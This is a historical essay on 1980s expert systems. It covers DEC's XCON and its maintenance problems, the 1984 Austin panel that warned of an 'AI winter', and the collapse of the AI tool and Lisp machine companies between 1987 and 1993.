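The best evidence that an expert system could save a company money came from XCON, which Johnson does not mention in his opening chapter. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) built its VAX computers to order, choosing from tens of thousands of parts. Some options required others, and space and power were limited. A missing filler for an unused slot could stop the machine from working. DEC's technical editors checked each order by hand, which caused delays, and attempts to write a conventional program for the job had failed.

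John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began working on the problem in 1978. In 1980 he and his colleagues delivered a program with about 750 rules. Unlike Mycin, which worked backwards from a question, XCON worked forwards from the customer's order. It looked for a rule whose conditions were true and carried out that rule's instruction, which added a detail to the design. The new detail could make another rule's conditions true, and the process continued until the design was complete.

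The University of Auckland has an English translation of one XCON rule, which helps decide whether a particular disc can go in a cabinet. Its first condition restricts it to the stage when XCON mounts options in containers. There were a great many of these tedious decisions, and a mistake could delay an installation for weeks.

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Both Middlesex and Time put the savings at $25 million a year, but neither explains how DEC calculated this or whether it deducted the cost of maintaining the program. If DEC had processed the same number of orders each year for six years, the savings would come to almost $1,900 per order. The true figure was probably lower, since DEC presumably processed more orders in the later years.

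Maintenance was a serious burden. According to Middlesex University, XCON needed expensive rewriting to get it working again. In a comment on Software Memories, a reader who helped move XCON from research into regular use at DEC says that McDermott would interview a DEC expert and add new rules, and the program would then loop endlessly. Someone would spend hours finding the cause with poor debugging tools, then run into another loop. To control this, the programmers added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order.

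The counter undermined one of the method's main attractions: programmers could add pieces of knowledge separately and let the computer work out when to use them. XCON also left some of the hardest parts of the job to ordinary Lisp code. These are one person's recollections from long afterwards, but other evidence supports the general complaint. Barker and O'Connor (1989), in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, cite a 1987 conference paper about coping with "the problems of a very large rulebase" in XCON.

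Even so, DEC kept using XCON, and by the late 1980s the program configured almost every computer the company sold. The task was narrow, DEC had many orders, and failures were easy to recognise because a badly configured computer would not work. According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. But its success was weak evidence for buying a tool from Teknowledge or IntelliCorp, because DEC had worked directly with a university and had its own staff to maintain the program. McDermott later co-founded the Carnegie Group, and DEC paid $2 million for a tenth of it in 1984.

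### Other savings and the number of systems in use

IBM also did well with a system for its own use. In April 1986 it introduced DEFT, which diagnosed faults during the final testing of large disk drives. Time reports that DEFT initially cost roughly $100,000 and saved $12 million a year. IBM supplied those figures and wanted to lead the market, but even a much smaller saving would have repaid the cost.

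American Express had one of the clearest successes among the start-ups' customers. In 1986 Inference won the contract to build Authorizer's Assistant, which helped staff decide whether to approve credit card purchases. The first prototype had 520 rules and took six months to build. Phillips reports that the productivity gain alone gave American Express an annual return of 45 to 67 percent on its investment.

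Estimates of how many expert systems were in use varied widely. Buchanan listed about sixty in 1986 that had reached field tests or routine use. Exhibit text from about the same time, now in the Computer History Museum's archive, put the number in industry at several hundred, including one that Campbell Soup used in canning. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* reports about 1,500 in use in mid-1987, with several thousand more under development.

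The figure of 1,500 comes from *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a 1988 book by Feigenbaum and two co-authors. Feigenbaum had co-founded two of the companies selling expert systems. Before the book came out, Time described it as a collection of success stories, and Feigenbaum told the magazine that every system he and his co-authors had examined had improved productivity more than tenfold. That result is less impressive if they were looking for successes. The total may well be about right, but it doesn't show the systems' size or value, since a small adviser on one employee's personal computer could count the same as XCON.

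### Hayes-Roth's artificial doctors

Frederick Hayes-Roth, Teknowledge's chief scientist, expected the technology to change much more than manufacturing and credit. He told Johnson that he would make "much greater use of doctors when they're artificial than when they're real". He said he could reach them by telephone, and they would not be impatient or think him an idiot. In Mind Matters' *Why Did a Prominent Science Writer Come To Doubt the AI Takeover?*, the science writer John Horgan recalls editing an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in which Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in medicine, law, finance and other professions.

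"Soon" was wrong, because the medical expert systems of the 1980s seldom reached even doctors, let alone patients at home. People now type or speak medical questions to AI chatbots, which is close to what Hayes-Roth wanted.

He was less certain about who would benefit. The department store Sears might offer legal advice in its shops and through terminals in people's homes, but he wondered how that would compare with IBM's legal help. People who already had the best human experts would probably also be better at exploiting expert systems. He was more confident that professional societies would feel threatened, because they controlled access to the knowledge that companies like his wanted to sell.

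## The 1984 warning of an AI winter and the downturn that followed

While Hayes-Roth looked forward to artificial doctors, other researchers worried about their funding. The Austin convention closed with a panel on whether AI could avoid, or at least survive, its own "dark ages". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is a transcript of the panel, published a year later. The discussion was more varied and less gloomy than Johnson's account suggests.

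### The panel in Austin

Drew McDermott of Yale, who chaired the panel, began with the "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He then described a worst case. Within five years, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme would collapse because its autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan for intelligent machines, would go nowhere, and the government would get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, and big companies such as Texas Instruments and Schlumberger would lose interest. There would be no money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

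McDermott said some people called this the "AI Winter", a play on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from a nuclear war would block the sun and cool the planet. He did not think the worst case, or even a milder version of it, was very likely, but he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. He thought the trouble would start in the AI groups that Xerox, Exxon, Hewlett-Packard and many other large companies were setting up. There were too few trained people to staff these groups, and many members had started by reading a book. The groups would produce less than their employers expected, and the company presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense that they had spent millions on AI and got nothing. Schank thought big business mattered because it influenced what the government considered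 worth funding, while what the public read in Time or Newsweek made no difference.

Schank also complained that researchers were giving up on science. A representative of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. He had also heard that the conference now accepted only completed work, which would exclude new and half-formed ideas. Schank admitted that he had overpromised too. Ten years earlier, a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He now told the audience that fifty might not be enough.

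John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would walk away. He said they might misjudge what AI programs could do, how much training the builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished system would make mistakes, but he expected them to learn from each error and adjust. He thought a manager who sent staff on a one-day course would know that this was riskier than hiring experienced people. He expected customers to keep trying as long as a reasonable share of systems were helpful. McDermott was on the panel as a Carnegie Mellon researcher, but he had co-founded the Carnegie Group the year before, so he had good reason to hope for patient customers.

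Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the machine makers and expert system companies fairly soon. He thought that a few important successes would keep up interest, and that government funding would continue and probably grow. A member of the audience reminded him that DARPA had funded speech understanding research from 1970 to 1975, then judged it a failure and cut it severely. Ohlander said the chances of that happening again were "nil".

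That episode helps explain why senior researchers took the danger seriously while their field was booming. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that AI as a whole grew steadily in the 1970s. Membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Any slowdown in DARPA's spending most affected a few leading laboratories, whose people were the most likely to give conference speeches and write memoirs.

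B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. He thought that useful commercial programs might be 10 percent AI and 90 percent other things, and that research might be better off if this commercial work split away from it. His main worry was the belief that simple methods would do anything if people added more rules or faster computers. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for Science, spent much of his time on the public's fears of unemployment and surveillance. He thought these fears were as strong as the public's inflated hopes, and that researchers should address them.

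Someone in the audience asked for examples of expert systems in successful use, apart from XCON, which was "fast becoming ancient history". John McDermott named several but admitted that, outside Digital Equipment (DEC), he did not know how regularly companies used them or how much money they saved. A speaker from a Fortune 50 company was less troubled. The company's four-person AI group was looking for modest applications and was already trying to stop using the term "AI". Schank said he wished he could hear in two years how it had worked out.

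### What Johnson reported

Johnson used the phrase "AI winter" in print in November 1984, about a year before the transcript appeared. This is an early printed use, though not necessarily the first, since Drew McDermott's remark shows that people were already saying it. In Johnson's definition, a disappointed business community and military decide that AI is a boondoggle and stop funding research. He blames a combination of high hopes, publicity and too little theoretical work.

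The article says "a growing number of researchers" anticipated such a winter. In the book, Johnson changes this to "some researchers", which better reflects the panel's views. The chairman considered a winter unlikely, and Ohlander, Chandrasekaran and John McDermott all expected something milder. Johnson quotes none of them. He quotes Schank for several paragraphs, accurately apart from some trimming, but chooses the passages about the decline of science. He omits the argument about badly staffed company groups, the closest the panel came to explaining how a winter would begin.

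Schank was an obvious choice because he was a prominent researcher and the founder of an AI company, Cognitive Systems. It sold programs that let people request information from their company's computers in English, using a limited vocabulary. Johnson notes the irony but does not mention that Schank opened his speech by announcing another company, which made educational software. Schank said the software contained no AI, to which a colleague had replied that it sounded like expert systems.

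The convention had grown nearly fourfold since 1980. Most of the corporate visitors had paid $175 a session for elementary tutorials. The fees helped the association cover its expenses, but Schank told the panel that tutorials would never turn anyone into an AI researcher.

Drew McDermott brought up the term "AI winter" on the panel. Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives a common but mistaken account, crediting the warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, who was not on the panel. It also describes a chain reaction in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, but Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

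Johnson presents the AI winter as something researchers feared and makes no forecast of his own. His chapter ends hopefully. He describes the pull between science and business as "the voltage that drives the field", and quotes Randall Davis of MIT, who had left physics for computer science because it took only about two weeks to reach its frontier. Edward Fredkin, another MIT scientist, imagines artificial minds moving into orbit for the sunlight. In the last scene, Fredkin is at home typing in a program about a mouse in a maze and looking for bugs. Johnson concludes that the excitement of AI lies in what people have yet to do.

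### The downturn from 1987 to 1993

The shake-out Ohlander had warned of came within about three years. In 1987 and 1988, all four leading tool companies lost money and cut staff. The trade news service Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge was dismissing 60 of its 200 employees and closing its direct sales operation. Teknowledge had lost $6.7 million in a quarter, including restructuring charges, on sales of $3.8 million, which were down 31 percent from a year earlier. The company blamed falling revenue from its tools, heavy spending on development and marketing, and price competition.

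Symbolics, the largest company in the AI business, was laying off 160 people, or 17 percent of its workforce, including the heads of engineering and sales, according to another undated Tech Monitor report. It had lost $18.1 million in one quarter after charges and expected to lose almost $5 million in the next. In the same quarter of the previous year it had made a profit of $3.1 million.

The four software companies fared differently. IntelliCorp was profitable again in 1989. The Carnegie Group had not yet made a profit by then, but Phillips reports that it went on to have eight consecutive profitable quarters under a new chief executive and grew to 175 employees. In 1992 it lost its defence business, which had brought in 40 percent of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. All four companies still existed in some form in 1999. None does now, according to *Implications for AI Research*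 (Senator 2026), a paper that compares the expert systems boom with the current one in large language models.

Strategic Computing had started in 1983. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, won support for it in Washington largely because he was willing to name the applications it would lead to. His colleague Robert Kahn thought technology was too uncertain for such promises. In Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh adds that the programme was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and only needed better hardware. Chandrasekaran had criticised much the same assumption in Austin.

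DARPA abandoned the autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, two years earlier than in Drew McDermott's worst-case scenario. Its leaders later shifted its computing research to high-performance numerical machines and, in the words of a history that Haigh quotes, swept Strategic Computing "under the carpet". The programme's speech recognition research went well, though, and the vehicle research it funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later work on self-driving. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the same history, calls the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature. According to War on the Rocks, DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993.

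Universities changed more slowly than companies. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh finds no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which reduced openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986 and bottomed out around 1999.

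The job market may have changed most of all. In 1984 companies were competing for the few new PhDs in AI. Usama Fayyad, who was finishing a PhD in the field in 1991, later recalled that no company would hire anyone who worked in it, according to *Someone Said This Would Happen*, a post on the blog A History of AI. That is surely an exaggeration, but it suggests that attitudes toward AI had changed a lot.

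The downturn matched Drew McDermott's warning only in part. He was right about the autonomous vehicle and the change of names, and roughly right about the timing. But Haigh goes too far in writing that by the end of the decade the disaster was taking place "just as described" by McDermott. Some start-ups survived, DARPA reduced its support without ending it, and corporate sponsors kept paying for Lenat's Cyc project until 1994, when it moved to a private company. Haigh himself points out that in South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the same years.

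### Disappointment and other causes

The researchers who feared a winter expected high hopes and weak theory to lead to disappointing programs, and funders to withdraw their money as a result. The hopes were certainly too high. Phillips reports that forecasts made in 1986 for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue was around $400 million, at most a fifth of what forecasters had promised investors. She warns that estimates of the industry's size vary a great deal between magazines, but not by enough to explain such a large gap.

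Improvements in ordinary computers hurt the Lisp machine makers more than disappointment with AI did. A specialised computer can command a high price as long as it does its job much faster than an ordinary one. But ordinary chips were improving rapidly, and their makers could spread development costs over far more customers. Once general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun and Apollo ran AI software well enough, a customer could be delighted with its expert system and still have no reason to buy another machine from Symbolics. In March 1988 Texas Instruments began offering a Lisp processor on a board inside an ordinary Apple Macintosh for $15,000 to $25,000, when high-end Lisp machines cost about $50,000.

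The tool companies made things worse for the hardware makers by leaving Lisp. The Carnegie Group and others rushed to rewrite their products in C, a language that ran on most computers, and Tech Monitor called this a "body blow" to Symbolics. They were responding to customers, whose computing departments wanted as few languages and suppliers as possible. An expert system was also much more useful if it could read a company's existing databases. With a system in Lisp, someone had to write the connecting software, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive.

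Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems from the 1980s went into regular use. This is hard to reconcile with Feigenbaum's count of 1,500 in use in 1987, unless most of the several thousand others then under development never reached regular use. She also finds that companies that avoided Lisp or dropped it early, such as Neuron Data, did better than those that waited, such as Teknowledge. The companies differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the trade reports. Customers who rejected Lisp were disappointed with how the product fitted into their business, which does not mean they thought AI was a boondoggle.

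The cost of maintenance is closer to what the researchers had in mind. Haigh reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and supporting software for its internal expert systems. DEC could afford them, because even at $150,000 a year each they would have cost less than $9 million, and the company claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. Few other companies had such a valuable application. Many had bought expert systems because human experts were scarce, then found that the specialists needed to keep the rules up to date were scarce too.

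Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a bold idea that might not work in practice, led to impressive prototypes in research laboratories, and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Those start-ups thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the most successful businesses in the world. An academic background and ambitious claims were therefore not enough to make a software company fail. Haigh argues that expert systems struggled because most companies could not build up the skills to use them effectively.

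Some of the trouble did come from the limits of the method. Senator lists the brittleness and lack of common sense that McCarthy had complained of, and adds the inability to learn. He also points out that many expert systems addressed only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's time, for example, so even a program that diagnosed perfectly would not have saved much time. Better theory might eventually have helped with the first three problems, but not with this one.

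The last step in the prediction is the weakest. Schank expected disappointed company presidents to turn the Pentagon against AI, and the government to stop funding it. In Haigh's account, DARPA cut back because several of its own projects had been disappointing, the Reagan administration was reducing budgets, and the agency's leaders had become more interested in other kinds of computing. Government cuts seem mainly to have hurt AI companies, rather than the other way around. Phillips argues that these companies had become dependent on government customers, so they suffered when DARPA cut its research spending in the late 1980s.

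She also gives the press a bigger role than Schank did, saying that in some respects it created the industry and then destroyed it. Her examples suggest that bad publicity was not enough by itself to destroy the industry. In 1985 newspapers and magazines were already warning about hype and reporting that venture capitalists had lost interest in AI, but by 1986 they were calling AI hot again.

The evidence suggests that cheaper computers did most of the harm to Symbolics, while the tool companies suffered mainly because their products were hard to install, connect and maintain. The kind of disappointment Johnson's researchers meant, that programs were less intelligent than people had hoped, probably mattered most at DARPA, which had promised Congress vehicles that could see and drive.

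### Rules in ordinary software

Expert systems outlasted the companies that sold them. In the 1980s people used the name for almost any program that automated a complicated process by applying rules. In the 1990s, Haigh writes, the software industry sold the same basic idea under the name "business logic", and rules became central to network security. Some AI groups inside companies carried on under other names, much as the Fortune 50 employee in Austin had planned.

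Senator gives the example of Oracle and other database systems, which acquired built-in rule processing. He also says that Inference's tool ART influenced CLIPS, a rule-based tool that NASA developed in the mid-1980s, and that IntelliCorp converted KEE to run on personal computers. He considers stand-alone expert systems a dead end, because large companies ran on databases and any AI had to work closely with them. This is close to what Chandrasekaran had hoped for, a small amount of AI inside a much larger program.

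People also went on building systems and calling them AI. In 1989 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence started a separate conference for applications already in use. By Senator's count, it had 30 papers in its first year and still had 16 in 1993.

Not every later program with rules in it counts as a success for expert systems, since programmers had been writing conditional instructions into ordinary software long before Mycin. Feigenbaum and his colleagues added knowledge engineering and the practice of keeping the rules separate from the program that combined them. The database and security products adopted parts of this, particularly the separate rules, and were useful without imitating a human expert. This did little for investors in the start-ups. Once rule processing was a standard feature of a database that a company already owned, the company had little reason to pay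 IntelliCorp $60,000 for it.
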